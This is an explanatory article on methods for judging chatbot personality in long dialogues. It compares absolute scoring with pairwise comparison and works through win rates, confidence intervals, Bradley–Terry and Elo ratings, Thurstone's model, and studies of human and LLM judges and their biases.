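# Pairwise win rates and absolute scores for judging personality in long dialogues

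## What is being judged, and the two ways of judging it

Developers who give a chatbot a personality need to know whether readers notice it. There are two basic ways to judge this. In absolute scoring, a judge reads one conversation and scores it on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two conversations, each with a different chatbot, and picks one. The judge can be a person or another AI model.

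Suppose a company instructs two chatbots, A and B, to be warm, dry-witted and direct. Each holds a 20-turn conversation with a user who is planning a move to another city. Both answer the questions correctly and make a joke or two. The company wants to know which has more of the personality it asked for.

The judging is meant to measure personality expression, which is the traits, tone and manner that a reader perceives in a speaker's words over a conversation. A chatbot's description of itself is a poor substitute. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, had language models play customers booking hotels and restaurants, each with one trait to act out. When the models filled in a standard personality questionnaire from the description of their trait, their answers matched it almost perfectly, averaging 4.9 out of 5. In the dialogues,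 some traits were much easier to see than others. Extraverted customers scored 4.9 on a visibility scale from 0 to 5, but customers told to be "closed" (the opposite of open to experience) scored 0.08, although the same instruction had scored 4.7 on the questionnaire. The closed customers wrote about seven words a turn, and the judges took this for a model's ordinary manner. Wit is probably easier to spot than reserve, and these were simulated customers, not assistants, but the gap is still reason enough to judge the conversation instead of the questionnaire.

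Expression also shifts with the setting. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, generated ten-turn dialogues and had a second model rate one speaker on the Big Five, psychology's usual set of traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). An instruction to speak emotionally or rationally changed perceived agreeableness more than an instruction to be agreeable did. Only AI judges gave ratings, so the results may not match what people would perceive. But if the ratings are roughly right, a fair test of A and B must put both in the same kind of conversation.

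Personality expression is hard to score, partly because, unlike a sum, it has no right answer to check against. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that open-ended chat usually has no reference answer, and that counting the words a reply shares with some model answer does not work either. Personality is also spread across the conversation. Dry wit may appear in turns 4 and 13, and warmth in turn 17, when the chatbot returns to a worry the user mentioned in turn 2. And because both chatbots are competent and have the same instructions, they are likely to differ only slightly. B may be a little drier, for example, and A a little quicker to apologise before disagreeing.

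### Absolute scoring and pairwise comparison

Zheng and colleagues coined the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for prompting a large language model to score or compare the outputs of other models. An LLM judge is cheap and fast, and it works from the same kind of written question as a human judge.

For absolute scoring, also called pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response or dialogue with no rival beside it. A prompt for the example might run:

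> Read this conversation between a user and an assistant. Going only by the assistant's words, how strongly does it come across as warm, dry-witted and direct? Answer from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very strongly) and give your reason.

Nagao and colleagues used this kind of prompt, with a separate score for each trait and an instruction to choose 3 when the evidence was weak.

The judge largely determines what counts as a 4. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) observes that, beyond the instructions in the prompt, a rating depends on what the judge model treats as a good output. Scores from different judges are therefore not directly comparable, and a 4 from one and a 3 from another may describe the same conversation. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026), four models rated the success of conversations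 between strangers from 0 to 10. Their scores were distributed quite differently, and one model's were consistently lower than the ratings derived from the participants' own survey answers.

Whole-number scales are also coarse. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score pairs of answers separately from 1 to 9. The most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and in 35% with a small Llama model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible score, and when the researchers averaged the scores weighted by those probabilities, the better answer had the higher average in about 70% of the tied pairs. The study tested the quality of single answers rather than personality, but one would also expect equal scores for two competent chatbots with the same brief.

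For pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses or dialogues together:

> Here are two conversations, each between a user and a different assistant. Both assistants had instructions to be warm, dry-witted and direct. Which one expresses that personality better? Answer A, B or tie.

A single overall choice of this kind is a holistic preference. If the question names one trait ("Which assistant is drier?"), the choice is a trait comparison, and the assistant that shows more of the trait wins, even if it is the worse conversationalist.

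A tie is a verdict for neither side. Some evaluators don't allow ties, while others use procedures that create extra ones. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped, because judges tend to favour one position, and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. Shoaeinaeini and colleagues asked human annotators and LLM judges which of two booking assistants would satisfy the customer more. The human annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while the LLM judges did so in 0.6% to 7.4% of pairs.

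### Judging each reply or the whole conversation

Judges can apply either method to each reply as it comes (per-turn judging) or to the finished conversation (whole-dialogue judging). Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, tried all four combinations with crowdworkers who exchanged six messages a side with chatbots. For whole-dialogue comparison, the question was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" For per-turn comparison, the worker chose between two possible next replies, one from each chatbot. For absolute scoring, the worker marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end.

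No combination was best in every case. A model with further training on dialogue beat a model trained only on Reddit posts in 93% of conversations under per-turn comparison but 70% under whole-dialogue comparison, perhaps because a reply that makes no sense is most obvious to the person waiting for it. Between a large and a small version of the same chatbot, per-turn comparison showed no clear difference (49%), while whole-dialogue comparison showed a slight edge for the large one (56%). These figures are out of date because chatbots no longer fail in the ways these did. But the second pair is closer to the case of A and B, and reading the whole dialogue helped a little there.

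Per-turn comparison has another drawback for judging personality. In Smith and colleagues' procedure, the reply that the worker chose became the next line of the conversation, so after a few turns each chatbot is continuing a text that the other partly wrote. Neither holds a 20-turn conversation of its own. Dry wit also does badly in a turn-by-turn count, because a chatbot can joke in only some of its replies without becoming tiresome.

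But judging a dialogue as a whole can hide lapses. In *SIT-Eval*, Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI tutor that leads a student to the right answer but gives away steps too early. In their tests, a simulated student created a situation at each turn, such as confusion or distraction, and an LLM judge checked the tutor's reply against the rules for that situation. Across eight models, tutors with similar overall scores differed widely on individual rules. Some of a personality can be written as rules like these, though not every shade of warmth. For instance, the dry-witted chatbot should stop joking when the user reports bad news.

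### Win rates and their margins of error

Evaluators usually summarise pairwise verdicts as a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins. With ties as half a win, the formula is:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ comparisons

If A wins 52 comparisons, loses 32 and ties 16, its win rate is (52 + 8) ÷ 100, or 60%, counting each tie as half a win. Excluding ties raises the rate to 62%, while counting only outright wins lowers it to 52%. LLM judges and people call ties at very different rates, so a win rate is hard to interpret without its tie rule. Per-turn verdicts also need a rule for combining them. In one comparison by Smith and colleagues, a chatbot won 67% of turns after the opening greeting, but 74% of conversations when each conversation went to the side that won more of its turns.

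A win rate from a sample of conversations also has a margin of error. The textbook standard error is √(p(1 − p) ÷ N), where p is the win rate and N the number of comparisons. For 60 wins in 100, the standard error is 0.049, and the 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the win rate, is about 50% to 70%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this formula for samples of fewer than a few hundred, because its intervals tend to be too narrow. In their simulations with 100 data points, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives a zero-width interval for a system that won 20 comparisons out of 20, as if its superiority were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 84% to 100% for 20 wins in 20, and from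 50% to 69% for 60 wins in 100.

By either formula, 60 wins in 100 is only just distinguishable from tossing a coin. A win rate of 55%, which may be all that separates two competent chatbots, needs about 400 comparisons before the interval clears 50%. These have to be separate comparisons. Five judges who read the same 20 pairs of conversations produce 100 verdicts, but if A happened to have a good day in one of those pairs, the luck counts five times. (Half-wins for ties are less of a worry: they make the interval slightly too wide.)

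The interval accounts only for sampling error. If an LLM judge systematically mistakes length for warmth, more comparisons will make the wrong answer look more certain. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, finds that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with people. The paper recommends using a small set of human labels to estimate the judge's bias and correct for it. Few evaluations make this correction. By a count that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

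### Bradley–Terry ratings and the Elo scale

With more than two chatbots, a plain win rate can mislead, because a system can earn a high one against weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Two systems of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. To fit the model, a program searches for the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Judges can skip many of the pairs (ten systems make 45) as long as some chain of comparisons connects all the systems.

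The basic model does not allow for ties. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots, has counted each tie as half a win and half a loss. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) instead builds on older models in which a tie is more likely when the two chatbots are closer in strength, and reports a much better fit to the Arena's votes.

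Leaderboards often show these strengths on the Elo scale from chess. A win rate of p corresponds to a gap of 400 × log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p)) Elo points.

| Win rate | Gap in strength (a − b) | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 382 |

The margin of error in a win rate carries over to the Elo gap calculated from it. A chatbot that wins 60 of 100 comparisons has an estimated lead of 70 Elo points, but the Wilson interval runs from about 1 point to 140.

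The model also assumes that all the systems can be placed on a single scale. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C 69% of the time. This assumption may not hold for a personality with several parts. A judge could prefer A to B for its wit, B to C for its warmth, and C to A for its directness, and no set of strengths can reproduce that cycle.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Ameli and colleagues explain that adding the same amount to every system's strength leaves every prediction unchanged, so analysts have to fix the zero point by convention, for instance by setting the average to zero. A rating therefore describes a system only relative to the others in its pool. If all ten chatbots in a pool are stiff and humourless, the least stiff comes top, and its rating doesn't show that users will find it cold. The same chatbot, giving the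 same replies, would come last in a pool of charming ones.

### Four positions

One approach is to compare whole conversations head to head, since judges may be better at telling two things apart than at placing one of them on a scale. Another is to score each dialogue alone, because seeing a second one can change what the judge notices, and because a company may need to know whether its chatbot is warm enough, not just whether it is warmer than another. In trait comparison, judges compare two conversations on a single trait, so a judge who has to say which assistant is drier cannot simply reward the more helpful one. Evaluators can also combine methods, using an overall preference to pick the winner and per-dimension ratings (separate scores for warmth, directness and so on) to explain the result. The choice depends largely on whether evaluators can remove judges' biases without also removing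 the personality, whether comparison still works when each transcript runs to many pages, and whether AI judges perceive the same personality that people do.

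## The case for head-to-head comparison

Supporters of head-to-head comparison argue that a reader who has just finished A's conversation and B's can often say which chatbot is drier, even if the same reader would hesitate between a 3 and a 4 for either one. They also distrust rating scales because raters differ in leniency, their standards drift from day to day, and scores tend to cluster near the top, leaving little room to show that one good chatbot is better than another. A rater who chooses between two conversations applies the same standard to both, however strict or lenient it is.

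### Telling things apart and placing them on a scale

Much of the evidence about perception comes from laboratory experiments with simple stimuli. In an absolute identification task, participants hear one tone at a time from a set of, say, eight that differ only in pitch, and name its place in the set. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews half a century of these experiments. People do surprisingly badly, even with neighbouring tones that they can tell apart almost perfectly in a set of just those two.

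Researchers measure the limit in bits. One bit is enough to identify two items without error, two bits are enough for four, and three bits for eight. Most estimates for the pitch of a tone are about 2.3 bits, or five tones. The limit is 1.7 bits for the saltiness of a solution, or about three strengths, and between 2.4 and 3 bits for the length of a line. Spacing the items further apart barely helps. In one experiment, participants made much the same errors with the narrowest set of tones, from 420 to 563 Hz, as with the widest, from 363 to 652 Hz, so the difficulty is not in hearing the difference between tones.

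Earlier items also affect each answer. People judge a tone as too similar to the one they just heard and, to a lesser extent, too different from the ones before that. If raters do the same with dialogues, a moderately warm chatbot will score higher right after a very warm one.

Psychologists disagree about why people discriminate between items better than they identify them. Stewart and colleagues propose that people judge each item by its difference from the previous one, without any lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested this by asking participants how much the length changed from one line to the next. Participants did poorly, and their errors followed a different pattern from errors in identification. Guest and colleagues think it more likely that people match each item against remembered examples.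 Their experiment also suggests that judging how much longer one line is can be hard even when it is easy to tell which is longer.

Unlike pitch, personality has many dimensions. Nobody can take in two 20-turn conversations at once, so the reader compares the second with a memory of the first.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, used a more varied set of seven tasks, giving each to 100 people on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs. Some people answered with numbers, while others saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value. The researchers turned the numbers into choices by comparing each person's answers to consecutive questions. When people judged how much of a box a circle filled, 6% of the direct choices were wrong, against 18% of the choices derived from numbers. The error rates were 17% and 46% for distances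 between cities, and 13% and 17% for ages in photographs. People also finished the comparison version faster in every task.

These results favour comparison, and differences in raters' leniency can't explain why, because both scores behind each derived choice came from the same person. The advantage must come from finer perception when comparing or from the awkwardness of answering in numbers. But it was small in the task most like judging personality, rating advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance. That task had no right answers, so Shah and colleagues measured how often people's verdicts conflicted, which was 29% of the time for direct choices and 31% for choices derived from scores.

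### Lenient raters, drifting standards and crowded scales

Research on dialogue supports the complaints about scales more directly. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) point out in *ACUTE-EVAL* that annotators differ in how high they score and how widely they spread their scores. The first systems annotators see also influence how they score the rest. A team with a new chatbot therefore has to rescore the old ones too. Smith and colleagues found that scores depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available. To make the results comparable, the researchers had to collect scores for all their chatbots at the same time.

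Scores crowd at the top of the scale most clearly when ordinary users give them. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) analysed 3,608 conversations about films between Amazon Alexa customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won Amazon's 2018 competition. After each conversation, the customer rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to talk to Gunrock again, and 44% of the conversations got a 5. An expert reread 50 of these top-rated conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. The paper also cites internal studies by the Alexa team, in which users gave several conversations the same score but had a clear order of preference among them.

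Two researchers then compared 400 pairs of the Gunrock conversations, choosing from each pair the one after which a user would be more likely to return. They agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but often disagreed with the customers' scores. When the scores in a pair differed by one point, the researchers preferred the lower-scored conversation 45% of the time, which is close to chance. When the scores differed by four points, they preferred it 16% of the time.

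This may reflect differences between the raters as well as the scale. The scores came from thousands of customers who had taken part in the conversations, while the comparisons came from two specialists who had only read them. A customer may have enjoyed a chat that a specialist finds clumsy. Since each score came from a different customer, differences in leniency alone could explain much of the disagreement at one point.

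### Thurstone's model of comparative judgment

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to get a scale from choices alone. He had in mind things like handwriting samples and children's drawings, which people can rank by excellence although no instrument measures it. In his model, a sample's perceived excellence varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve around a typical value. An observer comparing two samples picks whichever seems better at the time.

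If two samples have typical values far apart, the better one nearly always wins. If the values are close, the bell curves overlap and the worse one often wins by chance. The share of wins therefore indicates the distance between them:

S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the typical values, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two bell curves. The share of wins determines x through the normal distribution. For example, x is 0 for a share of 50%, 0.28 for 61% and 1 for 84%. The term r is the correlation between the two impressions on the same occasion.

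Thurstone describes two influences on r. An observer in a generous mood sees more excellence than usual in both samples, which makes r positive. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for things as complex as handwriting, but did not test this in the paper. In the simplest version, which Thurstone calls Case V, r is zero and the standard deviations are equal, so the distance is 1.414 × x × σ. The Bradley–Terry model is similar but uses a logistic curve instead of the normal one.

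Thurstone derived the law for a single observer who makes the same comparison many times. Applying it to a group requires assuming that the group is not split by "prejudices for or against particular elements" of a sample. Such a split is quite likely with personality, since some readers enjoy dry wit and others find it cold. If 60 readers in 100 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, A's win rate is 60%, but it could also be 60% if all 100 readers could barely tell A from B. Under the model, both cases count as a small difference, although a company would want to know which it had.

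### How many readings each method needs

Thurstone's model makes it possible to compare how many observations choosing and scoring require. Suppose A expresses the intended personality slightly better than B, by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Rater leniency has a standard deviation of 0.6, so a fairly lenient rater adds 0.6 to every score. All other noise, such as a lucky conversation or a distracted reader, has a standard deviation of 0.5 for each dialogue. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of observations needed is (1.96 + 0.84)², or 7.84, times the variance, divided by the square of the gap.

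If a different rater scores each dialogue, the variance of a score is 0.6² + 0.5², or 0.61. The difference between two such scores has twice that variance, 1.22. The company therefore needs about 239 dialogues for each chatbot (7.84 × 1.22 ÷ 0.2²), or 478 readings in all.

Now suppose one rater reads a dialogue from each chatbot and has to choose between them. The rater's leniency raises both impressions equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. The difference between the impressions has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71, so the 0.2-point gap is 0.28 standard deviations and A wins 61.1% of the time. A win-or-lose verdict has a variance of about 0.25, and the gap to detect is now A's win rate minus 50%, or 0.1114. Detecting it takes 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.1114², or 158 comparisons, each requiring two readings.

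Finally, the same rater could read both dialogues but give each a separate, fine-grained score. The rater's leniency again cancels out when the company subtracts one score from the other. The variance of the difference is 0.5, so the company needs 7.84 × 0.5 ÷ 0.2² = 98 pairs.

| Method | Dialogue readings needed |
|---|---|
| Scores from different raters | 478 |
| Forced choice by one rater | 316 |
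| Fine-grained scores from one rater | 196 |

The forced choice needs a third fewer readings than scores from different raters, but about 60% more than scores from the same rater. Most of the saving comes from having one person read both dialogues. Asking that person to choose instead of giving two scores loses information, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. If raters differed less in leniency, with a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.6, scores from different raters would need only 267 readings, fewer than the forced choice.

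So when the alternative is scores from the same rater, any advantage of comparison has to come from something else. People may perceive differences more finely side by side. In the example, the noise for each dialogue would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.39 for the forced choice to match the 196 readings. Shah and colleagues' results suggest that a fall of this size is plausible for circles and distances, but less so for taglines.

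The scale may also be too coarse or too narrow. Rounding scores to whole numbers adds about 1/12 to the variance of each, which raises the 196 readings to about 261, still fewer than 316. A narrow scale is a bigger problem, because if a rater would give both chatbots a 5 every time, no number of scores will reveal the gap, but a choice still can. The 196 figure also assumes that people can use a fine scale consistently and that the first score does not influence the second. The experiments on absolute identification give reason to doubt both assumptions.

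Shah and colleagues reach a similar but more general conclusion. As measurements accumulate, the error shrinks at the same rate for comparison and scoring, so comparison is better only if its noise is low enough to make up for its less detailed answers. They advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing. For personality, those items could be pairs in which the evaluator has deliberately made one chatbot warmer.

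Evaluators can also recover some of the lost information by asking how much better the winner is. In *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support dialogue, people and 16 language models continued the same 300 conversations, and annotators marked their preference between two continuations on a five-point scale. The annotators made 42,000 comparisons without a scoring guide and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.67). They judged which response felt more empathic or supportive, which overlaps with warmth but is not the same as expressing an assigned personality.

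### What happened when people judged four chatbots

The modern form of head-to-head judging for whole dialogues dates from ACUTE-EVAL. Researchers at the time usually compared single replies or scored whole conversations, and Li and colleagues combined the strengths of both by comparing whole conversations. Their annotators saw two finished conversations side by side, with the chatbots' lines in colour and the human partners' lines in grey, and chose one chatbot. When the same chatbot was on both sides, the choices split close to 50–50, as they should.

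Li and colleagues also tested the wording of the question. They showed about 20 annotators one pair of conversations in which one speaker was clearly better. 87% gave the same answer when asked which speaker was more interesting, with "boring" as the stated alternative, but only 70% did when asked which was "more boring to talk to". This is a small test with one hand-picked pair, but it suggests that an evaluator who asks about "personality" should try several phrasings first.

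Smith and colleagues then compared this method with the others. They tested the four combinations of scores or comparison, per turn or per dialogue, and added a fifth protocol in which workers compared two "self-chats", conversations that each chatbot had held with itself. The main chatbot was the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot, a system from Facebook. It had extra training on dialogue and a setting that made every reply at least 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Each of the three chatbots compared with it lacked one of these features. One had no minimum length, one had only 90 million parameters, and one lacked the extra dialogue training. Workers judged which chatbot they would prefer to talk to, which seemed more human and which was more interesting.

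Absolute scores don't directly give a win rate, so the researchers simulated one. They drew random samples from the main chatbot's scores and a rival's, and counted how often the main chatbot's score was higher. The table gives the main chatbot's win rate against each rival as a range across the three questions.

| Method | Rival with shorter replies | Smaller rival | Rival without dialogue training |
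|---|---|---|---|
| Per-turn comparison | 74–84% | 49–55% | 85–93% |
| Whole-dialogue comparison | 77–85% | 56–61% | 54–70% |
| Whole-dialogue comparison of self-chats | 73–83% | 55–57% | 61–66% |
| Per-turn scores | 52–60% | 52–59% | 60–64% |
| End-of-dialogue scores | 58–65% | 60–66% | 70–73% |

Whole-dialogue comparison did much better than end-of-dialogue scores when the chatbots differed in reply length. In the other two match-ups, it did worse on every question. The widest gap was on humanness, where readers of whole dialogues favoured the chatbot with dialogue training 54% of the time, compared with 73% from the scores.

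The question format may not be the reason. The workers who gave scores had talked to the chatbot, while those who compared whole dialogues had read other people's conversations. Taking part may have made senseless replies easier to notice, as it probably did in per-turn comparison (85–93%). The per-turn figures are also somewhat inflated because they leave out the opening turn and count conversations won instead of turns won. Counting every turn equally gives 71–81%.

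The lead for scores in the match-up with the smaller chatbot is less certain. It was only four or five points on each question, and the scores came from about 68 conversations per chatbot, so a gap that small could be due to chance. The study therefore gives no clear reason to prefer either method for a pair as close as A and B.

Comparison did give more consistent results for the same amount of work. The researchers divided the ratings into 45-minute blocks and calculated a win rate for each. The standard deviation between blocks was 6 to 9 percentage points with comparisons of self-chats and 14 to 16 with end-of-dialogue scores. This is largely because reading two finished chats takes less time than holding a conversation, so each block contained more judgments. A company that already has transcripts could save the same time by asking readers to score them.

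Smith and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicted each worker's final score from that worker's marks for the individual replies. Later turns had more weight, which suggests a recency effect, in which people remember the end of a conversation best. In the example of A and B, a joke in turn 4 could count for less than an equally good one in turn 19. Smith and colleagues did not measure whether people who compare finished transcripts also give later turns more weight. These readers can at least scroll back, although this gets harder as the transcripts grow from six turns a side to something like the 25-minute conversations that Züfle and colleagues gave to AI judges.

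Because no protocol was best throughout, the researchers tried a mixture called "PW combo", which uses one verdict from per-turn comparison for every five from comparison of whole self-chats. The mixture kept most of the sensitivity to reply length (73–81%). Against the chatbot without dialogue training, it did slightly better than self-chats alone (65–69%) but much worse than per-turn comparison. It did not help with the smaller chatbot (54–56%).

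### Sensitivity to the conversation or to its length

The strongest result in favour of head-to-head comparison is therefore the one about reply length, and it has two possible explanations. Longer replies may have made the conversations better in a way that people notice only when they see the alternative. Or the side-by-side view may have made the difference in length easier to notice, and workers may have taken length as a sign of quality. Smith and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that if workers tend to prefer longer replies, seeing both chatbots together makes those replies easier to pick out.

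In per-turn comparison, workers who chose the longer replies typically wrote words such as "information", "detailed" and "longer" in their reasons, while those who chose the shorter ones wrote "simple", "short" and "direct". These reasons fit either account, because detail can be a real merit in a conversation.

The scores are more informative than the side-by-side verdicts. Workers who talked to only one chatbot also found longer replies more interesting, rating them 4.22 out of 5 on average, against 3.76 for shorter ones. Their average ratings of how much they would like to talk to the chatbot were much closer, at 4.19 and 4.02. When chatbots were compared side by side, 77% of verdicts on that question favoured the one with longer replies. Most people use one assistant at a time, so their experience is probably closer to that of the workers who gave scores, for whom reply length seems to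 have made only a slight difference to how much they wanted to talk to the chatbot.

Smith and colleagues had no independent measure of which chatbot was better, so they treated the method that separated the chatbots most as the most sensitive. This standard is risky for judging personality. The company in the example asked for directness. If A pads its answers while B gets to the point, a side-by-side reader who is impressed by detail could give A a large and consistent win because of the padding. A direct comparison may also make irrelevant features of style other than length more noticeable. Repeating the comparison with transcripts matched for length would show how much of the win rate remains.

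### Whether AI judges also compare better than they score

The arguments about human perception may not apply to language models, but the problem of crowded scales clearly does. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, had scored from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61% of them a score of exactly 0.85. Its scores correlated only modestly (0.39) with those of GPT-5, a stronger model. But when it gave two answers different scores, GPT-5 also preferred the higher-scoring one 74% of the time.

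Sood concludes that LLM judges are more reliable for ordering answers than for measuring them. That is a good reason to be wary of the size of a gap between two scores, but it is not evidence for showing the judge both answers at once, because Sood's judge scored each answer separately and Sood compared answers by subtracting their scores.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) also tested direct comparison. In best-of-N selection, a system produces several answers to the same prompt and a judge picks the best. The paper measures recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random pick that the judge achieves. When GPT-5 separately scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, recovery was only 21%. The judge could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

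Landesberg then compared the two methods on the same 7,000 pairs of answers. Direct comparison reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores had tied but the reference labels favoured one answer. When the judge compared these answers directly, it made a choice in 98% of the pairs and was right in 79%. So it could often tell the answers apart, but the way it used the scale had hidden this. Its accuracy ranged from 66% for the smallest gaps to 94% for the largest.

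Comparison's advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers per prompt, where the judge either scored each answer once or compared all six possible pairs. Separate scores recovered more with both judges (26% against 12% for GPT-4.1-mini, and 80% against 69% for GPT-5), and the comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. The trials were small, with 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5. The figures can also change greatly with the test, as GPT-5's recovery from separate scores was 21% in the main benchmark and 80% here. Landesberg concludes that the benefit of comparison depends on the model and the setting.

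These tests all used single answers judged for general quality, so they provide little direct evidence about judging personality in a 20-turn dialogue. Choosing between two chatbots is closer to the test with pairs, where comparison did well, while a company choosing the best of several versions of its personality instructions is closer to the test with four answers. That company may also have a simpler way to reduce ties, which is to average repeated scores instead of comparing answers. When Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and averaged the results, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%.

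## The case for scoring each dialogue alone

The main argument for absolute scoring is that comparing two conversations exaggerates any difference between them, whether or not it is relevant. This may have happened with reply length in Smith and colleagues' study. Supporters add that a company often wants to know whether its chatbot is good enough, which a win rate can't show, and that the number of comparisons grows quickly as chatbots are added.

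### Ranking and level

Win rates and Elo ratings only compare chatbots with each other, so the one rated warmest may still be cold. An evaluator who scores each dialogue alone can set a minimum average, such as 3.5 out of 5, and check a single chatbot against it.

This works only if a 3.5 from the judge means what the company thinks it means. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the abstracts of 232 conference papers from 1 to 10. They also had it compare the papers in pairs, and converted the results into Elo ratings. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well. The rank correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.42 for the direct ratings and 0.41 for Elo. But the direct ratings were 2.1 points too high on average, and 87 papers shared the top score. With a pass mark of 6,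 the direct ratings failed only 4% of the papers that the reviewers had scored below 6.

Elo did much better at the same pass mark, failing 66% of those papers. However, Huang and Zhou had stretched the Elo ratings to fill the scale from 1 to 10, so the best paper would have received a 10 even if all 232 had been bad. In a larger run on 11,513 papers, they set each method's pass mark so that it failed the same share of papers as the reviewers did. Direct ratings then agreed with the reviewers' decisions slightly better than Elo did, although agreement was poor for both (kappas of 0.11 and 0.08). An LLM judge's scores may therefore rank dialogues usefully but misstate how good they are, and a company that wants to know how good they are needs people to score some of the same dialogues.

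### The number of comparisons

With n chatbots there are n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 10 chatbots make 45 pairs and 30 make 435. If each of 30 chatbots has 50 conversations, scoring them all takes 1,500 readings. Judging every pair on 50 conversations takes 21,750 comparisons, or 43,500 readings, and both numbers double if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Adding another chatbot takes 50 new readings with scoring and 1,500 new comparisons with pairing.

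Evaluators rarely compare every pair. Huang and Zhou's 232 papers make 26,796 pairs, but the two researchers used only 1,160 comparisons, an average of ten per paper. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) instead compared every system with one fixed baseline. With this method, thirty chatbots need 1,500 comparisons, the same as the number of scores, although each comparison involves two transcripts. However, two chatbots that both beat the baseline nearly every time are hard to tell apart. Scoring still takes less work, but the difference is smaller than the number of pairs suggests.

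### Distracted evaluation

The most direct evidence that comparison magnifies irrelevant differences comes from Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* They define distracted evaluation as a change in a judge's verdict caused by a feature that is irrelevant to the stated criterion. In their notation, x is the prompt, p the criterion, y an answer, and y_f the same answer with the distractor added. If y and y_f are equally good by criterion p, the judge is distracted when

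R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p)

where R is the judge's score or preference. The researchers tested three distractors: assertiveness (confident, authoritative phrasing), prolixity (long-winded, complex wording) and sycophancy (a flattering or overly agreeable tone). The judges were a small and a large model from each of two open families, Llama and Qwen. They scored answers separately from 1 to 7 and also compared them in both orders, with ties allowed.

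One dataset, IFEval-TweakSet, had 400 prompts that each combined a question with three formatting rules, such as using bullet points. A program can check these rules, so the researchers knew that the original and rewritten answers both followed all of them and that the right verdict was a tie. The judges gave the two answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons.

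The other dataset was MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers from six models. The researchers recorded which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model add a distractor to the losing answer without changing its facts or correcting its errors. In one example, the rewrite changed a bus's fare earnings from "$40" to "unequivocally $40". The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when they scored the answers separately. The figures were nearly the same for all three distractors, and large judges were no more resistant on average than small ones.

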